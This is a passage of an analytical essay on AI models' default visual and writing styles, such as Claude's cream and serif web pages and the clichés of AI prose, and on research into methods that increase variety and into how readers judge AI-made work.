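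Claude may rate warm colours more highly than other models do. It gave the off-white settings page originality scores of 4 and 5, and praised its cream and olive palette as a change from the usual blue and grey. The other two models' scores for the page averaged 2.25. Over all ten pages, Claude's average was only slightly higher than the others', at 4.75 against 4.48. The difference may be chance because it comes from one page, but developers who use Claude to judge its own designs would want to know about it.

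A consistent preference among judges can turn a rare style into the usual one. In the formula for preference training, a difference of d in reward multiplies one option's odds against another by e^(d/β). Suppose a model makes 5% of its pages cream and 95% white, the judges' scores favour cream by 0.2, and β is 0.05. The odds of cream rise from 5:95 to

(5/95) × e⁴ ≈ 2.9

The model will now choose cream on 74% of its pages.

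Typicality bias alone couldn't cause the change from purple to cream, because it only strengthens whatever is already most common. A taste for pages that look handmade or expensive would explain the preference for cream.

Rajasekaran's rules and the new default might reflect the same taste. If the people who wrote the rules and the people who guided the training both disliked the Inter font and admired magazine design, the rules and the default would be similar even if neither influenced the other.

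### Fashion and Anthropic's own brand

Serifs were spreading through AI branding before Anthropic published its design rules. In *The serif renaissance in AI branding, the typography of Severance*, Vadgama noticed them first at Claude and then at other companies, including Perplexity. The newsletter probably dates from spring 2025, because it discusses *The Electric State*, a film from that March, as a recent flop. A year later, Creative Bloq's *Why AI brands are obsessed with serif fonts* described the trend as a search for warmth and familiarity that was spreading to other kinds of branding.

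Claude could have learned the style from websites that followed this fashion, or directly from Anthropic's own. The accent colour supports the second explanation. A fashion for warm colours would explain an orange accent, but the orange is often close to #D97757, which suggests that Claude's branding is getting into other people's pages. This could happen through training data that includes Anthropic's pages, or through judges who are used to Anthropic's designs and see them as good taste.

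Anthropic's brand can't explain everything, though. Acid green on near-black looks nothing like it.

The styling of AI products also affects what people think AI design looks like. Nielsen's *The AI Aesthetic* associates cream, orange accents and serif typefaces with AI in its discussion of the interfaces of apps such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. People who use Claude every day may think of AI when they see a cream page, even if a person designed it.

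### Learning from other models' pages

Another possible cause is that models learn from pages that other models built. Once a style becomes common on AI-made websites, developers who collect training data from the web will pick it up. This would help the style spread between companies and survive from one model to the next. It doesn't explain where the style came from, because some model must have favoured it first. There was also little time between October 2025 and the following spring for new pages to appear online, enter a training set and change a released model. Training on examples that a company generates itself would be much faster.

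### Are people just noticing it more?

Once Coyier and Chayka had described the style, readers would notice it more often, including on websites that people had designed, even if its share of new websites stayed the same. The blogger behind Pixel Envy quoted Chayka's description and recognised the blog's own off-white background and rusty orange accents in it, writing "Well, darn."

When human designers adopt a style, such as cream websites, it can become more common but also a less reliable sign of AI. In the earlier example, a sign appeared in 20% of AI-made texts and 2% of human ones, and one text in ten was AI-made, so a text with the sign had a 53% chance of being AI-made. If the sign appeared in 10% of human texts instead, that chance would fall to 18% (0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.18).

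Attention can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic describes the habit in its own model and Coyier saw it in a template that Claude helped make. But attention may well explain some claims that the look is everywhere.

The rules probably helped spread particular fonts and effects, but the new default more likely came from a change in what Claude's training rewarded. Such a change would explain why the style appears without a skill file and why a rare palette could overtake a common one. The evidence is indirect, since Anthropic hasn't published the rewards or examples it used.

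### Experiments that would separate the causes

Some of these questions would be easy to answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's general guide still listed Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 among its current models. Researchers could ask each model for 200 pages with no design rules, 200 with only the 2025 bans, 200 with only the recommended fonts, and 200 with both, using the same mix of subjects, such as cafés and dashboards, in each group. If 40% of the pages in a group were cream, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large effect.

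If cream became common only when the bans were present, the bans would be shifting Claude to its next most common choice. If Fraunces became common only when the list of recommended fonts was present, Claude would be following the list too closely. If cream suddenly became common from one model to the next without any rules, the cause would be training.

To study the effect of taste, researchers could ask people and reward models to choose between versions of one page that differ only in colour and typeface. A consistent preference for cream and serifs would show that training on such preferences could produce the style. Developers could then train two copies of an open model with different judges, or add pages built under the 2025 rules to the training examples of only one copy.

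The colour codes could also help trace the style's origin. Changing each of the three components of #F4F1EA by no more than 3 steps gives 343 codes (7³) that most people could hardly tell apart. Designers choosing by eye would pick many different ones, so finding exactly the same code on many unrelated websites would suggest a common source. Archived pages from before 2025 would show whether the code was already popular. Researchers could also use the archives to measure how far the style has spread, by sampling new websites each month instead of relying on the ones that people had complained about.

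### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* no longer mentions cream. It warns that the model "may settle into a consistent default visual style", and replaces the example "don't use cream" with "don't use that color". Anthropic still says such instructions tend to move the model to another fixed palette. Either Sonnet 5's default style is less predictable, or Anthropic preferred not to name a style that might change with the next model.

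Anthropic's November table of differences between its models lists design defaults only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 cover other matters. The newer models may vary their designs more, or Anthropic may just leave the subject to the skill now. The guide that contains the table still includes Rajasekaran's October 2025 prompt, which warns about Inter, purple gradients and Space Grotesk. A developer who follows the guide and loads the current skill would therefore get both older and newer rules, aimed at different defaults.

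The skill also describes the cream style as current. Its September version says that AI design clusters around these traits "right now", and Opus 5 had been out since at least July. But the skill is about AI-generated design in general, so the list may not describe Anthropic's newest models.

OpenAI's current design advice overlaps with this list. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests telling the model to remove decorative numbering, and since June, Anthropic has warned against putting 01, 02 and 03 on content that isn't a sequence. The benchmark's coffee shop numbers the four steps from farm to cup this way. Since both companies have to correct this habit, one company's skill file probably didn't cause it. OpenAI doesn't describe a cream house style for its models, and the shared numbering habit isn't evidence that they have one.

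### What happened to "delve"

Prose offers an earlier example of what happens once people recognise a sign of AI writing. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and several other words ChatGPT was known to overuse became much less common in scientific abstracts soon after people began pointing them out in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common.

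Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the share of biomedical abstracts written with a model's help more than doubled between 2024 and December 2025, so the word's decline doesn't mean that scientists stopped using models. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors learned to choose or edit the model's output. Newer models may also use the word less. Either change would remove a notorious word but leave less noticeable habits in place.

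"Significant" is hard to notice as a sign of AI writing because people have always used it often. The web equivalent might be a soft grey shadow under a card. Nobody would suspect a model because of one shadow, so the habit can continue long after purple gradients have become widely mocked.

In October 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers listed disclaimers about sources, but not "delve", among the common signs of AI writing. This isn't evidence that disclaimers replaced "delve", because the volunteers may have overlooked the disclaimers at first, or a change in how people used models may have produced them. Similarly, complaints about cream after purple disappeared aren't evidence that cream replaced purple. An increase in "glimmer" after a ban on "shimmer" would be evidence of replacement.

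The test by Russell and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because the overuse of titles such as "Dr." appeared in articles that a model wrote with a guide to the known signs of AI writing. But the guide changed many things at once, so it isn't clear which instruction led to the overuse.

### An ordinary fashion cycle?

Websites were growing more alike long before models could build them. *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (Goree, Doosti and colleagues, 2021) used computer vision to compare images of about 10,000 websites from 2003 to 2019. The sites had become more similar since 2007, and the average difference between their layouts had fallen by more than 30%. The researchers also interviewed 11 experienced designers, and concluded that shared code libraries, standard colour schemes and the need to support mobile phones had all contributed.

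This makes it harder to blame AI for every similarity, or anti-slop rules for every new fashion. Designers grew tired of fake linen textures without using a skill file. Some uniformity is also useful. Nielsen points out that the three-line menu icon spread because phone screens were small, and that people now recognise it in many kinds of software. Other conventions disappear when fashion changes, and nobody can yet say whether the single italic word will become a useful convention or disappear too.

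The move from purple to cream partly fits this pattern. Serifs looked fresh because so many technology companies had used plain sans-serif type for a decade, and they will look less fresh as more companies adopt them. A rule against whatever is common at the moment works like fashion and goes out of date just as quickly.

AI speeds up the cycle and makes it less dependent on individual choice. The changes that Goree and colleagues measured took more than a decade, whereas Anthropic went from recommending Fraunces to listing it as overused in six months. A designer who is tired of a trend can ignore it while others carry on, but a new model can change the default for all its users the day they switch to it. AI can also spread a style to places where fashion alone might not have. A designer might choose cream and large serifs for a hotel because they suit hotels, while Opus 4.8 might use them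 for a hospital's dashboard because the brief had no instructions about colour.

A recognisable new style can still be less uniform than the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude used purple on 80% of its pages and a different palette for each of the rest. Two pages picked at random would share a palette about 64% of the time (0.8²). If Claude instead divided its pages equally between the three looks on the June list, two pages would match about 33% of the time, roughly half as often. People would still recognise every page as AI-made, because they would know all three looks.

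## What produces variety instead of another default?

One person can easily escape a default by asking for, say, a green background instead of a cream one. Keeping thousands of people who use the same model from getting similar pages is much harder, because each of them sees only their own.

Generic bans on the house style of Claude Opus 4.8 tend to switch the model to another fixed palette. Anthropic recommends two methods instead: the user can describe a concrete alternative, or ask the model for several designs and pick one. Researchers and designers have suggested other methods, and nearly all of them can help the individual user. There is less evidence on whether they make different users' results less alike.

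### A concrete specification

Anthropic's example of the first method is a prompt for the landing page of a supplement brand called AEFRM. It describes a cold, monochrome look, like misted metal, and lists five colours from pale grey (#E9ECEC) to near-black (#11171B). It excludes bright accents and specifies a 4-pixel radius for every corner and a square, angular typeface with wide letter spacing. The prompt also sets the order of the sections and how quickly the buttons respond to the mouse.

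This prompt leaves few decisions to the model's defaults. It names every colour, so the model can't fall back on cream. Unlike a ban, a specification also doesn't depend on the model having a good second choice.

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 follows such specifications precisely, so it will also follow the mistakes in them. For example, the AEFRM prompt specifies some text 4 to 6 pixels high, which is too small for most people to read.

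The user also has to know what they want. Nate Parrott, who built Claude Design, spends a lot of time writing prompts before he designs anything, often away from the computer. He warns in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* (Parrott, 2026) that Claude will otherwise pick "one of its favorite aesthetics". People who can't put a design into words can give Claude images as inspiration, or a photo of a sketch on paper.

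A specification produces one look, so it adds variety only if different people write different ones. If a thousand developers copied the AEFRM prompt, they would produce a thousand cold grey websites. Skill files make this copying easy. The design engineer Emil Kowalski has written one that turns personal taste in animation into strict rules, including a flowchart for choosing how a movement speeds up and slows down, and a limit of 300 milliseconds for most interface animations. It lets Kowalski's agents work in that style, but anyone can install it with a single command, and then their agents will too. The harm is probably small, since few visitors would notice that two websites time their menus the same way. They would be much more likely to notice if a shared file set the colours and typefaces.

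### Several proposals and a choice

For the second method, Anthropic's prompt has Claude propose four distinct visual directions before building anything. Each consists of a background colour, an accent colour, a typeface and a one-line reason. The user picks one, and Claude builds only that one.

The model can refer to its first proposal while it writes the second, so it has something to differ from. If the first is cream with a serif headline, the other three should not be. The final choice then depends on the user's taste as well as the model's.

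Parrott asks for ten options, expecting most to be bad and one or two to be good. He then has Claude produce five new versions that combine the parts he likes.

Anthropic recommends the four-proposal method to developers who used to raise the temperature for variety, and says it leads to meaningfully different directions each time. Anthropic gives no counts, so it is hard to know how much the method increases variety across users.

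Suppose a thousand café owners ask for a website, and each receives the same four proposals: cream with serifs, near-black with acid green, a newspaper layout and soft pastels. The four designs have almost nothing in common, but the thousand websites will have only four looks. If the owners split evenly, each look appears on 250 sites and the match rate (the chance that two sites picked at random share a look) is 25%. If 60% choose cream, 20% near-black and 10% each of the others, the match rate is 42% (0.6² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.1²).

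That is a great improvement if Claude would otherwise have given everyone cream. But if it would have used cream for half of the cafés and a different design for each of the rest, the match rate would have been about 25% (0.5²) without the four proposals. Offering them could then make the websites more alike, even though every owner had more choice.

A longer list of options adds variety only if people choose differently from it. If everyone gets the same ten options and agrees on which one is good, they all end up with the same website. Combining options helps more, because ten designs allow 90 pairings of a main design with a secondary one.

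Giving different users different proposals would be better still. If each owner were equally likely to choose any of a hundred directions, two cafés would match only 1% of the time. Anthropic partly addresses this by telling Claude in its prompt to tailor the proposals to the brief, so a café and a law firm should get different sets, but two cafés with similar briefs might not. An easy test would be to run one brief 200 times and count the different directions.

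### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling applies a similar idea to any open request. The model writes several answers with a probability for each, and a person or a program then draws one of them. Zhang and colleagues developed the method alongside their account of typicality bias.

The ready-made system prompt tells the model to respond to each query with five possible answers, each with a numeric probability. The model should sample them at random, either from the full range of answers or only from those with a probability below 0.10. The user can then type an ordinary request, such as "Write a short story about a bear."

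The method relies on the model's preference for typical responses. A model asked for one coffee joke tends to give a particular joke, but the typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set. When asked to name a US state, one model answered California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. The model writes these probabilities as part of its response, and they are not a readout of its internal ones.

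Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on continuing poems, continuing stories and writing jokes. They used 100 prompts for each task and collected 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows diversity scores from 0, where all the answers have the same meaning, to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
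| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

In one example, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary request, all three stories shown opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and the third about a DJ collapsing mid-song.

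Asking for five answers without probabilities achieved 89% of the gain between the first and third rows for jokes, 66% for poems and 59% for stories. Human ratings were more mixed. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ratings for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities. Ratings for pairs of stories barely changed with a list, from 2.74 to 2.76, but reached 3.06 with probabilities.

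An independent test found no consistent advantage from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model could find. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. A plain request for all the answers covered 76.3% in the system prompt and 92.8% in the user's message. The placement of the request therefore mattered more than the mention of probabilities. The results may not carry over to stories, which have no fixed set of possible answers.

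The extra variety can also reduce quality somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judge, scored the basic version 2.7 points lower than ordinary requests for two larger models and 4.3 points lower for two smaller ones. Poems typically scored in the 60s. Adding step-by-step reasoning, or asking for the answers over several turns, removed most or all of this loss and raised the larger models' scores. Users can get more variety by lowering the probability limit in the prompt, but quality falls if they ask for too many answers at once.

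The test is better evidence of variety among users than Anthropic's description of the four proposals. The 30 answers came from six separate requests for five, so 375 of the 435 pairs, or 86%, combine answers from different requests. The high scores therefore can't come only from variety within each list. But the scores cover all 30 answers. If users always pick their favourite and have similar tastes, the texts they publish will be more alike than the scores suggest. Picking at random avoids this, but it sometimes gives users an answer they like less.

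Producing five complete websites would take much longer than producing five jokes. A developer could instead ask for five combinations of colours, typefaces and layouts, each with a probability, have a program pick one at random using those probabilities, and build only that. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with image captions. When models wrote captions for "an astronaut on a horse" in the ordinary way, the resulting images were mostly photorealistic and set in deserts. Verbalized sampling also produced a storybook watercolour and a baroque painting.

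### The subject's own material

In its current Frontend Design skill, Anthropic tells Claude to take its visual choices from the subject's industry, materials and language. A toy for girls aged 8 to 11 should look very different from a dashboard for financial analysts. The page should open with whatever is most characteristic of the subject and use the client's real content throughout. If the brief doesn't identify the subject, Claude should propose one and confirm it with the client.

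This could give different users different results without coordination, because a bakery and a boatyard bring different material to the prompt. But two bakeries that supply only the word "bakery" may both get warm browns and a drawing of wheat. A photo of the green tiles behind one shop's counter would set its design apart. Parrott likewise advises companies to upload their logos, screenshots and slides so that Claude starts from their choices.

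In one graduate class, giving each website a different subject did little by itself to produce variety. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, analysed 73 websites the students built for 73 real businesses, from taco trucks to a Saudi industrial contractor. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a vibe-coding tool, and the grade rewarded original design that avoided a generic AI look.

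In one analysis, 64 of the 73 sites fell into six groups by appearance, though the number of groups ranged from three to twelve across 60 versions of the analysis with different settings. The largest of the six groups, 21 sites with a banner above a grid of identical cards, included two IT firms, a barber and an app about credit-card rewards. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which group its site was in. More than half of the sites used Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond for headings, and half used Inter for the text, so signs of the newer and older AI styles appeared together.

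Boussioux and colleagues conclude that the 73 projects led to roughly a dozen distinct designs. This is an effective number, which equals one divided by the match rate when designs are either identical or completely different. Their version also counts partial similarity, which makes it harder to interpret. If every pair of sites had exactly the average similarity, 0.228 on a scale where 1 is identical, there would be no groups, but the effective number would still be only about 15. Much of the result may therefore reflect what all small-business homepages have in common. The researchers plan to compare the sites with ones people built by hand or from templates, which would show how much the AI tools contributed.

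The students may not have supplied much real material, so the study doesn't rule out that such material helps. Nine of them recorded themselves at work. In the eight exchanges where the researchers could compare speech with typing, the students mentioned 38 requirements aloud but typed only 27. Their later prompts mostly asked for small adjustments, often with words such as "professional" or "modern" that would suit any business.

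### Notes on earlier work

Separate sessions share no memory. As a partial remedy, the current Frontend Design skill suggests that Claude jot down what it has tried if it has somewhere to keep notes. Anthropic's reasoning is that human designers remember their past work and try to do something new.

A studio that builds many websites could keep a file listing each client's colours, typefaces and layout. Claude could read it before planning the next site and avoid whatever appears most often. The skill already tells Claude to check its plan by imagining what it would design for a similar brief, and the file would replace some of that guesswork with a record of past designs. Anthropic reports no test of how well this works.

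The notes cover only one studio's work, so each studio's portfolio can be varied and still resemble every other studio's. If a thousand studios start with no notes, their first websites may all be cream and their second may all use Claude's next most common choice.

Only the company that runs the tool can see every user's designs. Boussioux and colleagues suggest that the company could tell users how common their layout is, for example that the tool generated 4,000 similar ones that week. They add that a restaurant may care more about looking different from nearby restaurants than from websites in general. The company could also use these counts to give different users different proposals.

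### Tools that ask before they build

Shin and colleagues place more of the responsibility on the tools. They reviewed 63 sources and tried six vibe-coding tools, and they identify two points at which users tend to accept a model's defaults, the opening request and the feedback on the finished page. For example, a user who writes "make the header 50% bigger" changes the header but accepts the model's defaults for the rest of the page.

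The paper blames tools that treat speed as the main goal and time spent thinking or comparing as waste. Its remedy is "productive friction", meaning deliberate pauses that make people consider a choice before they accept the model's version of it. It gives three examples:

- Someone asks for a website for a café in São Paulo. Before writing any code, the tool shows several sets of images, such as colourful patterns or the city's historic architecture, and asks which suits the café.
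- An employee builds a page that has rounded corners, although the company's other pages have sharp ones. The tool points out the difference and offers to apply the company's style.
- A menu next to the "Generate" button offers styles such as traditional Korean ink, so that the user can choose one instead of the default.

The paper proposes these pauses but does not test them. Some users might find them annoying and click the first option every time. The options could also become defaults themselves. If every café owner in São Paulo sees the same sets of images, the result is the same as with the four proposals. A model's idea of what looks Brazilian may also be a stereotype. Asking an open question, such as what is on the café's walls, would avoid both problems but require more effort from the user.

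The recordings of the nine students suggest there is room for such questions. Originality came up in only 15 of the 440 judgements they made aloud about the AI's work. They also spent 61% of the generation time just waiting, and a tool could use that time to ask about the next decision or show alternatives. These figures are provisional, because an AI model labelled the recordings and people have not finished checking its labels.

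Asking users questions may not be enough if they can't tell how common their answers are. Among the 58 students surveyed, those who felt more in charge of the design, or rated their site more highly, did not have noticeably more distinctive sites. None of the business owners and customers who gave feedback asked for a site to look less like others.

### One person's variety and everyone's

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) argues that disputes about AI and creativity often confuse novelty, which a single work can have, with diversity, which only a group of works can have. AI can increase novelty while reducing diversity.

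In the best-known early example, a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some writers received story ideas from a language model. Their stories were better on average, and the least creative writers gained most, but the stories were also more similar to each other than those of writers who worked alone. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes related studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as GPT-4's essays did.

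A newer experiment shows that the loss of variety depends on how people use the model. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had people write very short stories and explain strange events, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. They collected 50 answers for each task under 11 arrangements, ranging from people working alone to people copying the model's answer.

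Copied answers gained the most in quality and lost the most variety. People's explanations for the missing stars included aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. The three AI answers shown alongside them all involved dark matter drifting across space.

Results were much more varied when the model only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers. The explanations were even more varied than those from people working alone, and the stories were slightly less varied. Results were less varied when people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text. A research summary that Boussioux and colleagues cite reached the opposite conclusion, that AI narrows variety most when it helps with ideas. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people could request new ideas at any time and still had to write the text themselves, which may explain the difference.

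In most arrangements, variety was also higher when the system used five different models and a range of invented personas than when everyone used the same model.

The share of people who use AI matters too. Nguyen and colleagues' formula for variety, rewritten for the match rate, is

M(x) = (1 − x)² · M_people + x² · M_AI + 2x(1 − x) · M_between

Here x is the share of people who use AI, M_people is the match rate among those who don't, M_AI is the match rate among those who do, and M_between is the chance that someone from one group matches someone from the other. Suppose people working alone have 20 equally common ideas, so M_people is 5%. AI users have four other ideas, also equally common, so M_AI is 25% and M_between is zero. If 10% of people use AI, the overall match rate falls to 4.3%, because the four new ideas add to the pool. If half use it, the rate is 7.5%, and if everyone does,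 it is 25%. A style can therefore make the web more varied when a few people use it, but more uniform once it becomes popular.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated the effect of different shares of people using AI by mixing answers from separate groups, not by tracking people as they adopted it. With the more varied mix of models, variety in some arrangements was highest when only some people used AI.

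People's incentives matter as well. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which some participants were rewarded for the quality of their writing and others for being original compared with their peers. Those rewarded for originality produced more diverse writing. They still used AI, but copied less of its text word for word.

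The students who built the 73 websites also had an incentive to be original, because originality counted towards their grade. No comparison group worked without that incentive, so the sites might have been even more alike otherwise. The students may also have found it harder to act on than writers would, since many people who use vibe-coding tools can't build a different layout by hand, while a writer can easily replace a model's sentence.

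## Does removing the signs improve the work, and what does it do to human writers and designers?

On one view, the signs of AI writing are symptoms of missing content. A model calls a library "a testament to what a community can achieve" because it has nothing specific to report about the library, and deleting "testament" only hides the gap. On another view, repetition is itself a fault. A reader who has seen a phrase in forty announcements will find it tedious in the next, even if that announcement is full of useful facts.

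If the symptom view is right, readers should care little about surface edits and a lot about better material, whereas if the repetition view is right, an editor should be able to improve a text by changing only its wording.

### Editing AI prose

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of them, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits kept roughly the same meaning, as judged by an automatic measure of similarity.

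Most of the editing was therefore on the wording, which fits the repetition view. But some of the other edits illustrate the symptom view. A model had written "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer changed this to "time to think of what to say" and added, "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black." The original phrase was a cliché, but it also hid the fact that the model hadn't specified what was unsaid. A ban on "unsaid words" would have removed the cliché without supplying that detail.

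Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which: the model's original, a writer's edit, and an edit by the same model after it had seen examples of the writers' corrections. On average, the writers' edits ranked 1.5, the models' edits 1.99 and the originals 2.51, where 1 is best. So editing improved the prose, and the models' edits improved the average rank about half as much as the writers' did.

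The models did equally well whether they looked for faulty passages themselves or a writer marked them, so their weakness was in rewriting. They could simplify flowery prose, but they mostly failed to fix passages that lacked detail. Paragraphs that the writers rated highly needed fewer corrections for clichés and awkward wording than poorly rated ones, but about as many for missing detail.

A second study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained models on these edits and used them to produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. A scoring model trained on the same material picked the best version. Nine professional writers gave its choice an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.26 for the first draft. A random pick from the versions that scored no worse than the draft ranked 2.09, only slightly better than no editing. Most of the gain came from choosing carefully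 among many attempts, which a rule file doesn't do.

The same study looked at how much the content matters. Models wrote passages from prompts of about 30 words, then from prompts of 150 to 200 words that supplied most of the content. The models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10 with the short prompts. The three newest models scored about 7 with the detailed prompts, while creative-writing students who worked from the same details scored 8.6.

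This suggests that better material helps but doesn't make up for weak writing. However, the scores came from the scoring model, which the researchers had trained to give award-winning authors a 10 and published creative-writing students a 7.5, so part of the gap between people and models comes from that training. The gain from adding detail is more believable because it comes from comparing models with models.

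### Experts and other readers

Professional writers may notice faults that other people don't mind. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with models trained on famous authors' books included 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 other readers with college degrees. In each comparison, they chose the better written of two unlabelled excerpts, one by a person and one by a model. The table shows how often they chose the model's excerpt. The figures for ordinary models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

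| Readers | Ordinary models with a detailed prompt | Models fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Creative-writing experts | about 27% | 58% |
| Other college graduates | about 57% | 70% |

The general readers preferred the ordinary models' prose even with its clichés. The experts, but not the general readers, were less likely to choose an excerpt if AI-detection software gave it a high score. Removing the signs of AI from a short story may therefore please an editor at a literary magazine but make no difference to most readers.

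Both groups liked the models' writing more after fine-tuning. The human writers and the models worked from detailed descriptions of what should happen in the excerpt, so the improvement must have come mainly from how the excerpts were written. That counts against the idea that style is only a symptom. But fine-tuning changed rhythm, imagery and much else along with the clichés, so the result doesn't show what removing the clichés alone would achieve.

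Tests like this also tend to understate the harm of repetition, because readers don't tire of a name like Elara after seeing it once. A fairer test would give people twenty stories in a row, some from a model with anti-slop rules and some from the same model without them, and ask which set they would rather keep reading. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The closest evidence is a comparison of 18 models in *SlopBench*. Visitors to a website saw two texts and picked the sloppier one. Across the models, these judgements had almost no correlation with a count of repeated openings, stock phrases and similar habits (−0.12, where a strong link would be close to −1). But the votes were so noisy that the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.55 and 0.37. The result neither supports nor rules out using such counts to measure quality.

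### When readers know or suspect

Readers' opinions of a text may also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude, with either a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. The average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

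The label had a much larger effect on how much work people thought the story took. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 minutes for Claude. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, though enjoying it may have led them to guess longer.

Other experiments have found a penalty for AI. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes research in which people rated creative writing lower when they learned that AI had produced some or all of it, a bias the researchers found hard to reduce. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites evidence that the loss of trust arises when people believe some of the texts are AI-made and others aren't. Todasco and Cesare's readers each saw only one story, which might help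 explain the different result. Their study was also too small to detect a slight penalty.

Readers' suspicion of AI writing complicates any test of anti-slop rules. Removing a phrase they associate with AI might raise their ratings just by making them less suspicious, even if the writing is no better. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell readers that AI wrote every version and see whether they still prefer the edited ones. The writers who ranked the edited paragraphs had already spent weeks correcting AI text, so they probably assumed that a model had written all the drafts. Their preference for the edited versions therefore probably reflects a real improvement.

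Better style doesn't answer every objection to AI writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant wrote of a letter of encouragement, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice", and a list of banned phrases could not have given the letter that voice.

### Attractive pages with basic faults

The symptom problem is clearer in web design, because a page can look finished and still not work. Besides the broken menu links and pale text on the two restaurant sites, Coyier reported on CodePen's blog that the sites had several faults a visitor might never see. One site had a single-field form whose label wasn't properly connected to the field. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may then fail to announce what to type. The other had an attractive list that the code didn't identify as a list, so a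 screen reader couldn't tell users how many items it contained.

Neither removing purple gradients nor asking a model to check a screenshot for signs of AI would fix these faults. Yet they are easier to correct than a generic style, because software can detect a missing label or text with too little contrast. Coyier points out that Claude Code could probably repair them quickly if asked. Two websites are too few to show how common the faults are, and cheap hand-built sites may well have just as many. It would be useful to run the same accessibility checks on a large sample of AI-built and hand-built sites.

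In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested whether popular skill files make web pages better. They gave ten AI systems detailed specifications based on well-designed websites and had another model judge the results. The average score was 4.65 out of 5 without a skill, and between 4.54 and 4.67 for each of the eight web-design skills. The variety of styles barely changed either. With or without a skill, pages generally scored lower on adapting to different screen sizes than on navigation or interaction.

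The scores were already close to the maximum, so there was little room to improve. The detailed specifications also left fewer choices to the models' defaults than a typical short request would. The eight skills offered general design advice as well as prohibitions, and didn't include Anthropic's Frontend Design. So the test is good evidence that a popular design skill may add nothing to a detailed brief, but weaker evidence about anti-slop rules.

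Users can't assume that an agent will read a skill file. When the researchers installed a skill and gave no further instruction, the agents opened it in about 48% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 20%. In the main tests, the researchers told the agents to use it.

The posters in the same study show why quality and variety need separate tests. One skill, with 117 instructions about what the model must do and 28 about what it must never do, raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.05. It also made the posters more alike, as did the other three poster skills.

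### The case for defaults

A familiar layout can be better for users. Creative Bloq's *Everything looks the same. Now what?* partly attributes the similarity of modern interfaces to design systems from Google, Apple and Microsoft, which were meant to make software orderly and accessible. If a café's website hides its opening hours behind an original symbol, it may avoid looking AI-generated but lose customers who can't find the hours.

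Defaults can also help people who can't afford a designer. Coyier thought that generated sites, despite their faults, might raise the standard of cheap web design. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that a skill that included 101 page layouts raised the design score of slides from 3.20 to 3.91. With it, one of the weaker models came close to the overall score of Claude Opus without a skill. The slides scored slightly lower on completeness and accuracy, perhaps because the model had to fit the content into the layouts.

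Looking templated mainly hurts businesses that need customers to remember them. Creative Bloq argues that when every company in a field looks the same, buyers choose by familiarity and price. That matters more to a new chocolate brand than to a plumber whose customers want a phone number. The plumber might reasonably accept every default except the pale grey text, which is hard to read.

### Designers who avoid the AI look

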